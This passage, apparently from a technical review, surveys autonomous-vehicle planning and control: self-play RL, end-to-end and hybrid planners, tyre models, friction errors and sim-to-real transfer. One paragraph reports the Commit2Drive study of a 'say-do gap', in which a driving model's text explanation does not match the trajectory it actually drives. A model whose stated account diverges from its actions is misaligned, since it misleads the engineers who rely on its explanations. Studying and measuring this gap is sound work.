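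Each simulated road user had its own random weights on the parts of the reward. Some drove cautiously, some were likely to run red lights and a few would drive against traffic. No driver could observe another's weights or destination, so the policy had to handle road users whose intentions were hidden.

Some skills appeared only after extensive training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 3 million km of training, cars in the far lane sometimes merged successfully, and after 90 million km all of them did so reliably.

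Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the finished policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. On Val14 it scored 93.8 with reactive traffic, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner in their table. On Longest6, a set of long routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored 92, compared with 83 for a hand-written expert driver. In Waymax, a simulator that starts from scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged that only five were both caused by the policy and avoidable. Most of the others involved simulated cars swerving into it or scenarios that began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping.

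In a separate endurance test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, meaning collisions or driving off the road. This is not comparable with the figure the paper gives for reference, that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, because the test conditions were easier than real driving. The same policy drove every other car too, with settings that put safety first, and the researchers switched off the random disturbances to the cars' motion used in training. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, without having to find them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that the work was done entirely in simulation and that its value on real vehicles remains to be shown.

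Smaller projects have not matched these results. On one set of CARLA routes, the Tartu policies trained by Sisask and colleagues scored about 30, while Gigaflow scored 93. The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on much less simulated driving. The researchers also traced part of the gap to mismatches between their reward and CARLA's rules.

Self-play can also produce a policy that drives well only among copies of itself. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies that caused almost no collisions in that setting. Among IDM cars, the policies' collision rate was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily with more training. The researchers credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with reducing this problem.

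A small amount of human data may also help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play on 100 maps cut the rate of at-fault collisions among IDM cars from 28.9% to 16.8%. More variety in the maps helped more, and training on 10,000 maps without human data cut the rate to 3.2%.

### From camera images to a path

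PDM-Open and the Gigaflow policy both take lists of lanes or objects as input, whereas an end-to-end system takes sensor data. UniAD is a well-known research example of an end-to-end system. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it stayed closest to the human path but drove poorly. Its modules track objects, map the road, predict movements and estimate which areas other vehicles will occupy. A learned planner uses the modules' internal signals to output six positions over the next three seconds, and a final optimisation step moves these positions away from areas that other vehicles are likely to occupy.

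When such a system crashes, it is hard to tell whether perception or planning failed. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) separates the two by keeping UniAD's perception and replacing only its planner. The paper tests 16 textbook planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recordings of real drives. Nine scored higher than UniAD's planner. The best one searches for a drivable path round stationary obstacles, then optimises the motion along it. It scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner.

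The difference was largest in situations like the one with the parked van. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times. In one scenario, the car stood 20 m ahead, and UniAD's planner drove into it after four seconds. The textbook planner steered round it using the same perception output. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's when another car was deliberately steered at the vehicle.

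These results show a weakness in UniAD's planner rather than in learned planners generally. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

*Vision-language-action models* are a more recent kind of end-to-end system. Developers start with a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, then train it to drive. They hope its general knowledge will help in situations that driving data rarely include. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), for example, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model with about three billion parameters. It uses some of the model's layers to set up two specialised parts, one for understanding the scene and one for producing the trajectory.

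Some of these models also output their decision as text, such as "overtake the van", but the trajectory may not match the text. *Commit2Drive* (2026) measures this mismatch as a "say-do gap" and adds a training step to make the trajectory follow the stated decision. An engineer investigating a crash therefore can't assume that the text describes the manoeuvre the model had planned.

Generating text also takes time. *BLUE* (2026) skips this step on most camera frames and still had the highest driving score of the methods it was compared with on Bench2Drive, the usual benchmark for these models. Bench2Drive has 220 simulated routes, each about 150 m long according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), so it tests single manoeuvres rather than long drives.

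In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four general-purpose AI models steer a real Toyota Corolla at low speed round a course of cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while the model was processing. Each model had up to three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point.

### Letting rules choose between plans

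Learning can support a conventional planner instead of replacing it. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a network only predicts how obstacles will move, guides the planner's search or adjusts its settings. In other hybrids, a network proposes whole trajectories and conventional software chooses between them.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid of this kind. In every cycle, PDM-Closed and a largely learned planner called FlowDrive* each propose a trajectory. A simple check rejects any trajectory predicted to cause a collision within two seconds. A scoring formula then compares the remaining proposals, giving the most weight to the time before a possible collision, less to progress and least to comfort. If neither passes the check, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

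The hybrid planner by Distelzweig and colleagues normally follows the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, but when all 15 of PDM-Closed's candidates score zero, an RL policy suggests manoeuvres instead. This helps when PDM-Closed would otherwise wait indefinitely, for example behind a van that isn't going to move.

### Does the 2023 ranking still hold?

Le Large and colleagues compiled scores for many planners on Val14 and on interPlan, a smaller benchmark with rarer and more interactive situations. These are some of the scores with reactive traffic:

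| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Gigaflow | RL | 93.8 | Not reported |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Planners that rely on imitation alone have improved a lot since 2023, but those in the table still score below PDM-Closed on both benchmarks. Gigaflow and Mosaic now score higher than PDM-Closed on Val14, but only by about two points.

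Such small differences mean little, because Val14 is too easy. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve it. They therefore built two harder tests of 1,000 scenarios each from Waymo's recordings. One is a random sample, and the other contains the most interactive scenes, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic.

With traffic simulated by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the rule-based planner PDM-Closed beat the paper's reinforcement learning (RL) policy by 63.7 to 58.8 on the random scenes, which represented routine driving. It lost by 24.0 to 46.7 on the interactive scenes, where the car had to negotiate with other traffic. The paper's hybrid planner scored highest on both, with 65.8 and 48.5. No planner did well on the interactive scenes, even though the tests left out traffic lights and stop signs.

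Planners' scores also depend on the simulated traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with a different model of reactive traffic, and the learned planners' scores clearly improved. Part of the rule-based planners' advantage in 2023 may therefore have come from how the simulated cars behaved.

### What companies disclose

Companies with vehicles on the road describe their planners mostly in outline. Waymo describes a foundation model (a large network that serves many driving tasks) and a separate component that checks the model's trajectories. Wayve and Tesla describe their systems as end-to-end. Nvidia, which supplies driving software to Mercedes-Benz, describes an end-to-end network running alongside a conventional safety system. The truck developer PlusAI says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it trains with self-play because the most dangerous interactions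 are rare on the road.

Outsiders can learn the general approach from outlines like these, but not how much of the driving comes from the network, what its loss or reward contains, or how often a check overrides its output.

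## How accurate must the controller's vehicle model be?

A planned path is useful only if the car can follow it, whether an optimiser or a neural network produced it. With model predictive control, this depends partly on the *model mismatch*, the difference between the motion the controller's model predicts and the car's actual motion. Feedback can correct the effects of a small mismatch. But if the model overstates the tyres' grip, the car may enter a bend too fast for any steering command to keep it in its lane.

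### Three models of the same car

The *kinematic bicycle model* from the parked-van example leaves out tyre slip, mass and friction, so it sets no limit on how hard the car can corner. It predicts a sideways acceleration of v² tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. With L at 2.7 m and the wheels at 3°, that gives a realistic 1.2 m/s² at 8 m/s, but 17 m/s² at 30 m/s, about twice what the tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The model is generally good enough for city driving, where the tyres hardly slip, according to *A Tricycle Model to Accurately Control an Autonomous Racecar with Locked Differential* (2023).

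The *dynamic bicycle model* adds the car's mass, its resistance to rotation and the sideways forces on its tyres. A tyre produces sideways force when it points slightly away from its direction of travel, and the angle between the two is the *slip angle* α. For the front tyres,

α = δ − arctan((v_y + a r)/v_x)

where v_x and v_y are the car's forward and sideways speeds, r is its turning rate and a is the distance from its centre of gravity to the front axle. The simplest version makes the force proportional to α. This linear tyre has no maximum force, so the model still overstates grip in hard manoeuvres.

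Real tyres reach a peak, which the *Pacejka tyre model* represents with the curve

force = D sin(C arctan(Bα))

D is the peak force, roughly the friction coefficient μ times the weight on the tyre, and B and C set the curve's shape. The comparison of the two tyre models below uses illustrative values of B = 10 and C = 1.5, with α in radians.

| Slip angle | Linear tyre | Pacejka tyre |
|---|---|---|
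| 2° | 52% of peak force | 48% |
| 6° | 157% | 94% |
| 10° | 262% | 100% |

The linear tyre model is therefore accurate to within about 10% up to roughly half the peak force. This limit corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 4 m/s² on dry asphalt (μ ≈ 0.9), but only about 1.5 m/s² on packed snow (μ ≈ 0.3).

The Pacejka model describes a tyre in a steady state and may miss its response to rapid manoeuvres, according to *Learning-Based On-Track System Identification for Scaled Autonomous Racing in Under a Minute* (2024). Its basic version also treats braking and cornering separately, although they share the same grip. A tyre that uses 80% of its grip for braking has only about 60% left for cornering, because the squares of the two shares can add up to at most 1. A bicycle model has only one wheel per axle, so it can't represent weight shifting from the inner to the outer wheels in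 a bend.

Near a standstill, the simplest model works best. *BayesRace* (2020) describes how the Pacejka model breaks down as forward speed approaches zero, because the slip-angle formula divides by that speed. The racing controller in *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) uses a kinematic model up to 8 m/s and gradually blends in the dynamic model above that speed.

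Musiu's *Vehicle Dynamics and Friction-Adaptive Model Predictive Control in Autonomous Racing* (2026) compares vehicle models inside MPC controllers that drive a detailed simulated race car. With the standard kinematic model, the controller reached 70% of the car's performance. Adding a linear tyre model raised this to 88%, and a nonlinear one raised it to 100%. The differences would be smaller in ordinary traffic, because a racing controller tries to use all the available grip.

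### What a wrong value costs

A car's shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². From 30 m/s (108 km/h), this is about 51 m when μ is 0.9 and 153 m when μ is 0.3. If the planner is set for 0.9 but the actual value is 0.3, the car is still moving at 88 km/h at the point where it should have stopped.

The highest speed at which a car can follow a bend of radius R is √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. For a 50 m radius, that is about 21 m/s at a friction coefficient of 0.9 and 12 m/s at 0.3. A car that enters the bend at 21 m/s on the more slippery surface can turn no tighter than a radius of about 150 m, so after one second it is about 3 m outside the intended path.

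Smaller errors matter as well. If the friction coefficient is 10% below the assumed 0.9, the car needs almost 6 m more to stop from 30 m/s. A 0.2-second delay before the brakes respond also adds 6 m.

Slope matters most on slippery roads. On a 10% downhill gradient, the 51 m stopping distance grows to about 58 m, but the 153 m distance grows to about 230 m. Extra load doesn't change the distance given by the stopping formula, because a heavier car also presses harder on the road. However, if a 1,500 kg car takes on 300 kg, the same braking force produces 17% less deceleration, so the controller has to brake harder to compensate.

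Tyres also change during use. *SPLIT* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) attributes most of its model's error to tyre forces, which vary with wear, temperature, pressure and the road surface, but it doesn't measure the effect of wear separately.

A trailer adds a moving part that the controller can steer only indirectly. In reverse, a small angle between the vehicle and its trailer tends to grow, and the trailer may eventually jackknife, folding towards the vehicle.

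### Delay between command and movement

Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, measured these delays on a production Mercedes-AMG sports car. On average, the steering lagged behind its command by 140 milliseconds and the engine's torque by 280 milliseconds. The researchers wanted the car to drift, or corner with its rear tyres sliding. Delay does more harm in this unstable state than in ordinary driving. In simulation, oscillations became catastrophic once the delay exceeded 95 milliseconds.

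Their remedy uses the motion model to calculate where the car will be 170 milliseconds after the measured state, given the commands the controller has already sent. The controller then chooses its next command for that future state.

Without this prediction, the real car swung more and more widely until it spun. With the prediction and some extra braking to control speed, the car drove a figure of eight at 45 to 52 km/h and stayed within 1.1 m of its path. Werner and colleagues have not proved the method is stable, and they tested it only on circles and figures of eight.

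### Why friction is hard to measure in advance

A car on a straight road uses little of its grip, so it moves almost the same way on dry asphalt and on snow. The difference appears only when the car brakes or turns hard, and by then it may be going too fast for the snow.

*Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) used simulation to compare predictions from data recorded at friction coefficients of 0.5 and 1.1. The predictions differed in corners, so the car's recent motion helped to reveal the friction there. On straights and in gentle bends, they were too similar to be of much use. Recent motion was also a poor guide just after the car began a manoeuvre or reached a different surface.

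A planner can allow for uncertain road friction by assuming it is low, but this makes the car slower on dry roads. With 50 m of clear road ahead, a car can stop from almost 30 m/s at a friction coefficient of 0.9, but only from about 17 m/s at 0.3. A planner that always assumed 0.3 would therefore drive more than 40% slower than necessary on a dry road with the same clear distance. Engineers face the same trade-off between caution and speed when they choose the safety margin for tube MPC.

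### Fitting the model before the drive

Engineers usually start with *offline identification*. They drive the car through test manoeuvres and record its commands and motion. An optimiser then adjusts B, C and D to make the model reproduce the recording as closely as possible.

*Learning-Based On-Track System Identification for Scaled Autonomous Racing in Under a Minute* describes a faster way to find the Pacejka tyre parameters of small race cars. A neural network first learns the errors of a rough model from ordinary laps. The model and network then generate simulated data, from which the software calculates the parameters.

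The result applies to particular tyres on a particular surface, so racing teams often have to repeat the work at a new track. The car can also meet conditions that the engineers did not test. In *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (2026), a full-size race car went faster in its final run than it had in practice, and the controller's model ignored how the team had distributed the car's weight for oval racing.

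### Learning the model's errors

Engineers can keep the physical model and learn a correction to it, often with a *Gaussian process*. After each step, the software compares the predicted motion with the measured motion and stores the error with the driving conditions. For the next prediction, it combines errors from similar conditions, giving most weight to the closest matches, and adds the result to the model's output. Where it has no similar examples, the correction shrinks to zero, leaving only the physical model's prediction.

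The difficulty is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of stored examples. Li and colleagues reduced it by describing the conditions with only the front and rear slip angles and the motor torque. They also sorted the examples into cells of at most ten, so that a new measurement changes only one cell. An update takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the model can improve while the car is moving.

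In simulation, this correction cut the lap time from 109.35 to 98.6 seconds over ten laps, while an earlier Gaussian process method reached 104.75 seconds. On a real electric chassis, limited to 15 m/s on a 579 m track, it cut the lap time from 60.12 to 55.72 seconds. The chassis also cornered harder, with its peak sideways acceleration rising from 0.68 to 0.80 g.

### Neural motion models

A neural network can replace the tyre curve or the whole motion model. Much of the early work on real cars involved drifting, where standard tyre models are least reliable. In *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (2023), a customised Toyota Supra drifted at up to 45 mph with a tyre model learned from less than three minutes of driving. The researchers' summary, *Our ICRA 2023 outstanding paper award finalist highlighted by IEEE Spectrum Weekly* (UT Austin), reports a fourfold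 improvement in tracking over a standard tyre model.

In *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (2024), Broadbent, Weber and colleagues at Stanford replaced only the formula for the front tyres' sideways force with a neural network. Their full-size car followed its path significantly better when the front wheels were braking, which suggests that the network had learned effects missing from the standard formula.

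In *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole motion model with a neural network, but only in simulation. The network takes four consecutive observations and commands, spaced 0.05 seconds apart, and predicts how the speeds, turning rates and controls will change. This short history helps because it contains clues about conditions the vehicle can't measure directly. The training data covered friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, all on flat ground.

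The researchers used the network in an MPPI controller and compared it with a physical model that assumed a friction coefficient of 1. Each controller reversed the vehicle in 72 runs of 25 seconds, at target speeds of 30 and 50 km/h. The controller with the learned model completed 62 runs, and the one with the physical model completed 41. Most failures were stalls, and the vehicle jackknifed once with each controller. The learned model performed well on slopes, which were absent from its training data, but with both snow and slopes it completed 10 of 18 runs, compared with 6 for the physical model.

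### Adapting during the drive

*Online adaptation* changes the model as conditions change. Many times a second, the software predicts the vehicle's next state, measures the actual state and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. The Gaussian process used by Li and colleagues adapts by adding examples, while other methods adjust tyre parameters or a neural network.

*Drifting with Unknown Tires* (Toyota Research Institute, 2024) describes a controller that learns online well enough to drift a production car after changes to the car make the controller's original model inaccurate. *Adaptive Planning and Control with Time-Varying Tire Models for Autonomous Racing* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2024) presents a method that learns the tyre curve during driving, but demonstrates it only in simulators.

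Adaptation can also go wrong. Li and colleagues warn that online parameter estimates often fit the most recent measurements too closely and may never reach the true values. Adaptation also can't give early warning of a model error, because the error shows only once the car uses enough grip.

### Predicting straight from recorded driving

Beerwerth and colleagues use recorded data instead of a tyre model. Their controller stores many short recordings of commands and movements, each with a past and a future part. It weights and combines these recordings so that the combined past matches what the car has just done and the combined future matches the commands under consideration. The movements in that combined future are the prediction. The optimiser chooses the commands and the weights together to keep the predicted path close to the desired one.

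In simulation, the researchers tested this on a track with frictions of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, using recordings from only the lowest and highest frictions. The controller wasn't given the friction, but recordings from the right surface usually fitted the car's recent motion better and so received more weight. Over a lap, the car's median distance from the racing line was 13.7 cm, compared with 13.3 cm under conventional nonlinear MPC.

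However, the separation was incomplete. On the slippery section, where friction mattered most, the controller's predictions matched a friction coefficient of about 0.77, but the true value was 0.5. The controller therefore still overestimated grip where this was most dangerous. It also failed on a new track that required speeds beyond those in its recordings.

### Does better prediction give better control?

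The tractor-trailer tests suggest that a controller can work well with poor long-range predictions. When Chen and colleagues used the learned model to predict five seconds of reversing, its typical error in the angle between tractor and trailer was 79° to 101°, too large for the prediction to be useful. The controller still usually succeeded because it measured the vehicle's state and replanned every 0.05 seconds. The learned model predicted position better than the physical model did, with typical errors of 2 to 4 m compared with 6 to 8 m.

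Giving the physical model the true friction improved its position predictions in only four of eight test segments, forwards and in reverse, so friction was not its only serious weakness.

Beerwerth and colleagues found a case in simulation where the worst predictions gave the best tracking. One version of their controller drove the slippery section using only recordings from the high-friction surface. It predicted that the car would cut further inside the sharp corners than the car actually did, so the controller turned in less. This happened to bring the car closer to the racing line.

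Their experiments with real 1:18-scale cars showed closer agreement. They recorded driving on rubber tyres and on the same tyres covered in smooth film, then tried each set of data on both. These are the median errors:

| Recordings used | Film-covered tyres: prediction | Film-covered tyres: tracking | Rubber tyres: prediction | Rubber tyres: tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tyres | 1.69 mm | 1.5 cm | 1.56 mm | 1.1 cm |
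| Both sets | 1.72 mm | 1.6 cm | 1.52 mm | 0.9 cm |
| Other tyres | 2.08 mm | 3.0 cm | 1.47 mm | 0.7 cm |

On both kinds of tyre, the car tracked its line better when the model's predictions were better. But the low errors in the bottom right of the table partly reflect slower driving, since that car took about 5% longer per lap than with recordings from its own tyres. On the film-covered tyres, the wrong recordings made the controller overestimate grip, so the car lapped slightly faster and strayed twice as far from its line. Underestimating grip is therefore the safer mistake, but an average prediction error doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates it.

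Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPE*, compared three learned models of a 1:43-scale race car in simulation, under increasing noise and disturbance. Under MPC, all 33 runs with their own model finished, compared with 21 and 14 for the other two. In most of these tests, though, the controller and the simulated car used the same learned model, so changing the model also changed the car.

The published lap times also exaggerate the difference, because each failed run counted as 15 seconds. With an adaptive MPC controller, the paper's model averaged 5.82 seconds and the next best averaged 8.80, but the eight laps that the next-best model completed averaged about 6.5 seconds.

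One test isolates the effect of the controller's model by changing it while keeping the simulated car the same. With the wrong model, the car strayed further from its intended path and left the track in tight corners. This shows that mismatch harms control, but not which model would suit a real car, because the controller that performed best had an exact model of the simulated car.

*SPLIT* provides the most relevant evidence for road safety, from emergency manoeuvres with the real chassis. In one, the chassis had to slow from 14 to 5 m/s within 20 m while changing lanes. With the physical model alone, the controller commanded too much braking and steering at once. The rear tyres lost grip, the chassis hit cones on both sides and the researchers stopped the run. With a correction learned from less than a minute of racing, the chassis steered less sharply and hit nothing.

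The correction also prevented cone strikes in a double lane change at 14 m/s and an obstacle-avoidance test at 10 m/s. Li and colleagues made only one run per controller in each manoeuvre, all on uniform concrete, so the tests did not include a sudden change in friction, such as a patch of ice.

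## Does a policy trained in simulation work on a real vehicle?

A reinforcement learning policy trained in a simulator adapts to the simulated tyres, brakes, cameras and drivers, whether or not they resemble real ones. If the simulator is inaccurate, the policy can learn the wrong behaviour before it is used on a vehicle. Gigaflow's policy was trained this way and never controlled a real car. Other teams have tested simulator-trained policies on real vehicles, mostly at low speed and for few runs.

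### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define two gaps. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulator and the real world, in how the vehicle moves, what its sensors report, how its motors and brakes respond, and how the whole system is set up. The *performance gap* is the difference in how well one policy does in each:

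performance gap = |J(simulator) − J(real world)|

Here J is the policy's expected total reward. If J is instead the success rate, a policy that succeeds in 95% of simulated runs and 60% of real ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. A small gap is a good sign only if the policy drives well in the simulator, because a policy that always fails in both settings has a gap of zero.

A large reality gap doesn't always cause a large performance gap. Suppose a simulator overstates the tyres' grip by 20%. A policy that never uses more than half the available grip will drive almost the same on the real car, while a racing policy may leave the track. The simulator therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the policy can tolerate the differences that matter for its task. Aljalbout and colleagues consider a perfect copy impractical because friction, sensor noise and delays are too complex to reproduce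 exactly.

Training can make simulator errors more harmful, because it reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulated physics is wrong. If the simulated car stops in 10 m and the real one needs 15 m, a policy rewarded for speed will learn to brake 10 m before an obstacle, which is too late for the real car.

### Fitting the simulator to the vehicle

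One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate through offline identification, which engineers also use to fit a controller's tyre model. To tune a simulator, they replay the real vehicle's recorded commands in it and adjust the simulator's parameters to bring the simulated path closer to the real one.

Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, did this for a wheelchair-sized electric vehicle. An optimiser tried 500 sets of parameters against recordings of straight driving, a turn, a circle and an S-curve. They then replayed a figure of eight that they had left out of the fitting, and the typical position error fell from 0.853 m to 0.111 m.

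That figure describes the simulator, since no policy was driving. The "real" positions also came from counting wheel rotations, which misses sideways slip. The fitted parameters may differ from the true physical values. The air drag coefficient, for example, rose from 0.2 to 1.1, and Amano and Azumi describe the new values as corrections to the simulator rather than measurements. Such corrections may not hold in manoeuvres unlike the recorded ones.

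In a separate test, they trained a policy in a simulated corridor to steer round a cardboard box using small camera images, then ran it on the real vehicle without further training. The box stood 2 or 3 m ahead, and the vehicle's speed limit was 0.3 m/s. The vehicle avoided the box in every real trial, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials. The researchers didn't try a policy trained in the unfitted simulator, so we can't tell how much the better fit helped.

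### Training in many different simulators

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator rather than trying to make it exact. At the start of each training run, the software draws new values for uncertain properties. For a car that smooths stop-and-go traffic, *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) lists mass, air drag, engine output, engine response and tyre friction. Developers can also vary delays, lighting and sensor noise. They train the policy to maximise its average reward across all these versions, hoping that the real vehicle will resemble one of them. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with some of robotics' most impressive results, including champion-level drone racing.

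Training on varied simulated conditions often makes a policy overly cautious. Suppose that taking a bend fast earns one extra point on a dry road and loses 20 points on a slippery one, and that the policy can't tell which road it is on. If 10% of the simulated roads are slippery, driving fast changes the average reward by 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1 points, so the policy learns to drive slowly everywhere. If only 2% are slippery, driving fast gains 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58 points on average, so the policy learns to drive fast and crashes on the slippery roads. A policy that performs well on average can therefore still fail in the worst conditions, even if its training included them.

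Some policies avoid this trade-off by estimating the conditions as they drive. The true friction and mass are known in simulation, so a network can learn there to infer their effects from the vehicle's recent motion. But the estimate may come too late for the first slippery bend, as it may with a controller that adapts its tyre model.

### Correcting the commands

Engineers can also fit a model of the difference between simulated and real motion, and add its output to the simulator's predictions before training the policy. This *residual correction* uses the same idea as the Gaussian process that corrects a tyre model. Another version leaves the simulator unchanged and corrects the policy's commands on the real vehicle.

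Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Speed Cornering Control and Real-Vehicle Deployment for Autonomous Electric Vehicles*, used such a correction to make a consumer electric car drift round tight corners. Their RL policy first drove each corner in a detailed simulator, producing a path and a set of commands. On the real car, MPC compared the actual motion with that path 100 times a second and added corrections to the policy's commands. These are the results for two corners, both with a radius of 11 m:

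| Controller | U-turn (180°) | Right-angle turn (90°), wet road |
|---|---|---|
| RL in the simulator | 4.52 s | 2.81 s |
| RL alone | Failed at 101° | Failed at 47° |
| MPC alone | Failed at 142° | 6.43 s |
| RL with MPC corrections | 4.81 s | 3.19 s |

The policy failed on both real corners, despite good times in simulation. Zhao and colleagues blame the failure mainly on changes in grip as the tyres slid and heated up. The MPC controller used a linear tyre model, which is unsuitable for a long slide. The policy and MPC together completed both corners, at up to about 38 km/h.

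The researchers also tested how far the training friction could be from the real value. They measured a friction coefficient of about 0.8 to 0.9 at the site and trained policies at values from 0.55 to 0.95. With corrections, the car finished both turns for training values down to 0.65, although at 0.65 the U-turn took 7.24 seconds. At 0.55 it finished neither. Most of these policies trained on a surface more slippery than the real one, which is the safer mistake, and the highest training value was only slightly above the measured range. The researchers don't report how many runs each result represents.

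### Giving the path to a conventional controller

A policy's output also affects how well it transfers. The same pedal command produces different motion on different cars. If the policy instead outputs a path, which describes the motion itself, a conventional controller can handle the particular car's steering and brakes.

In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues trained a policy with the kinematic bicycle model, which ignores tyre slip. They then trained a second network to predict four seconds of the policy's driving. On the road, the computer moves a virtual car along the predicted path, and the real car follows about a tenth of a second behind. A Stanley controller steers the real car based on its heading error and its sideways distance from the path. The virtual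 car waits for one step if the real car falls too far behind, and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead. The learned network therefore controls a virtual car that moves exactly as the simulated car did in training.

The researchers report one 1.9 km drive on a closed, paved test area, at up to 40 km/h. The real car stayed an average of 2.9 cm from the virtual car's path, with a maximum error of 18.5 cm near the start. Because these errors are distances from the virtual car, they mostly measure the Stanley controller. The researchers did not assess the learned driving separately. The policy only had to follow a path and speeds recorded from a human driver, and it received no information about other road users.

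Steinecker and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as robust to changes in tyres, friction and weather, although they did not vary any of these. They acknowledge that it may fail in extreme cases such as drifting. A conventional controller can compensate for small differences between cars, but it can't make a car follow a path that needs more grip than the road provides.

### Translating what the policy observes

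A policy that avoids obstacles also needs observations like those in its training. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained policies in CARLA using a perfect overhead map of the scene, then ran them on a Ford E-Transit van with one forward-facing camera. Their *observation bridge* labels the camera's pixels as road, vehicle and so on, then projects the labels onto flat ground to imitate the overhead map. Their *action bridge* turns the policy's desired speed and curvature into commands for the van. For a bend of radius R, the steering angle is arctan(L/R), where L is the distance between the axles. A 20 m bend needs about 10° on the van and 8° on a car with L of 2.7 m, so the bridge can convert the same policy output into a steering angle for either vehicle. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes.

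The imitation map matched the true map poorly. In 200 simulated images, its road area had an overlap score of 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, and its scores for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights were close to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policies further in simulation with the imitation map. Even so, the CARLA success rate of their best policy, DriveVLM-RL, fell from 57% with the original inputs and commands to 37% with the action bridge and 27% with both bridges.

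On the van they tested DriveVLM-RL and an older policy, VLM-RL, which had learned from a simpler reward. A safety driver took over when necessary. These are the successful runs:

| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Pass a static obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Both policies used the same bridges, so good translation alone does not make a policy safe on a real vehicle. Even with DriveVLM-RL, the safety driver had to step in during 4 of the 20 stop-sign runs. All the tests took place on one day in one city, with speed capped at 15 km/h.

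The real tasks were also easier than the simulated ones, which explains how the success rate could be higher on the van than in CARLA. When Huang and colleagues tested DriveVLM-RL in four simulated towns it had not trained in, it succeeded in at most 10% of runs, with or without the bridges. They conclude that the bridges can help with a new camera and a new vehicle, but not with unfamiliar roads.

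### How far do slow tests support claims of robust transfer?

Aljalbout and colleagues list driving slowly among the ways to shrink the reality gap, so it is a sensible precaution for a first test. But a slow test leaves out much of the problem, because a vehicle needs 11 times as much sideways acceleration to take the same bend at 50 km/h as at 15 km/h. The tests of the wheelchair-sized vehicle and the van therefore provide evidence about cameras, software and basic steering, but very little about grip in an emergency.

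The small number of runs also limits the evidence. Fifteen successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 51% to 91%. Repeating the same task on the same day would narrow that range only for those conditions. To support a claim of robustness, researchers would have to vary the load, surface, weather and location, and report how often the policy failed under each condition.

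To check whether simulation predicts which policies will work on a real vehicle, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend testing several policies in both settings and calculating the correlation between their results. Huang and colleagues' tests come closest to this, but they ran only two policies on the van. With both bridges, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 8 of 30 simulated runs and VLM-RL in 6. On the van, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 49 of 60 runs and VLM-RL in 21. The simulator ranked the two correctly, which would happen half the time by chance, but the difference between them was much smaller in simulation than on the van.

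### A hundred cars on a motorway

The CIRCLES trial of 2022 tested learned control in much more demanding surroundings, although the software controlled only speed. On busy motorways, small changes in one driver's speed can grow as the drivers behind react, until traffic far back has to stop. A car that drives more steadily can damp these stop-and-go waves, as members of the team had shown earlier with a partly automated car on a closed circular track.

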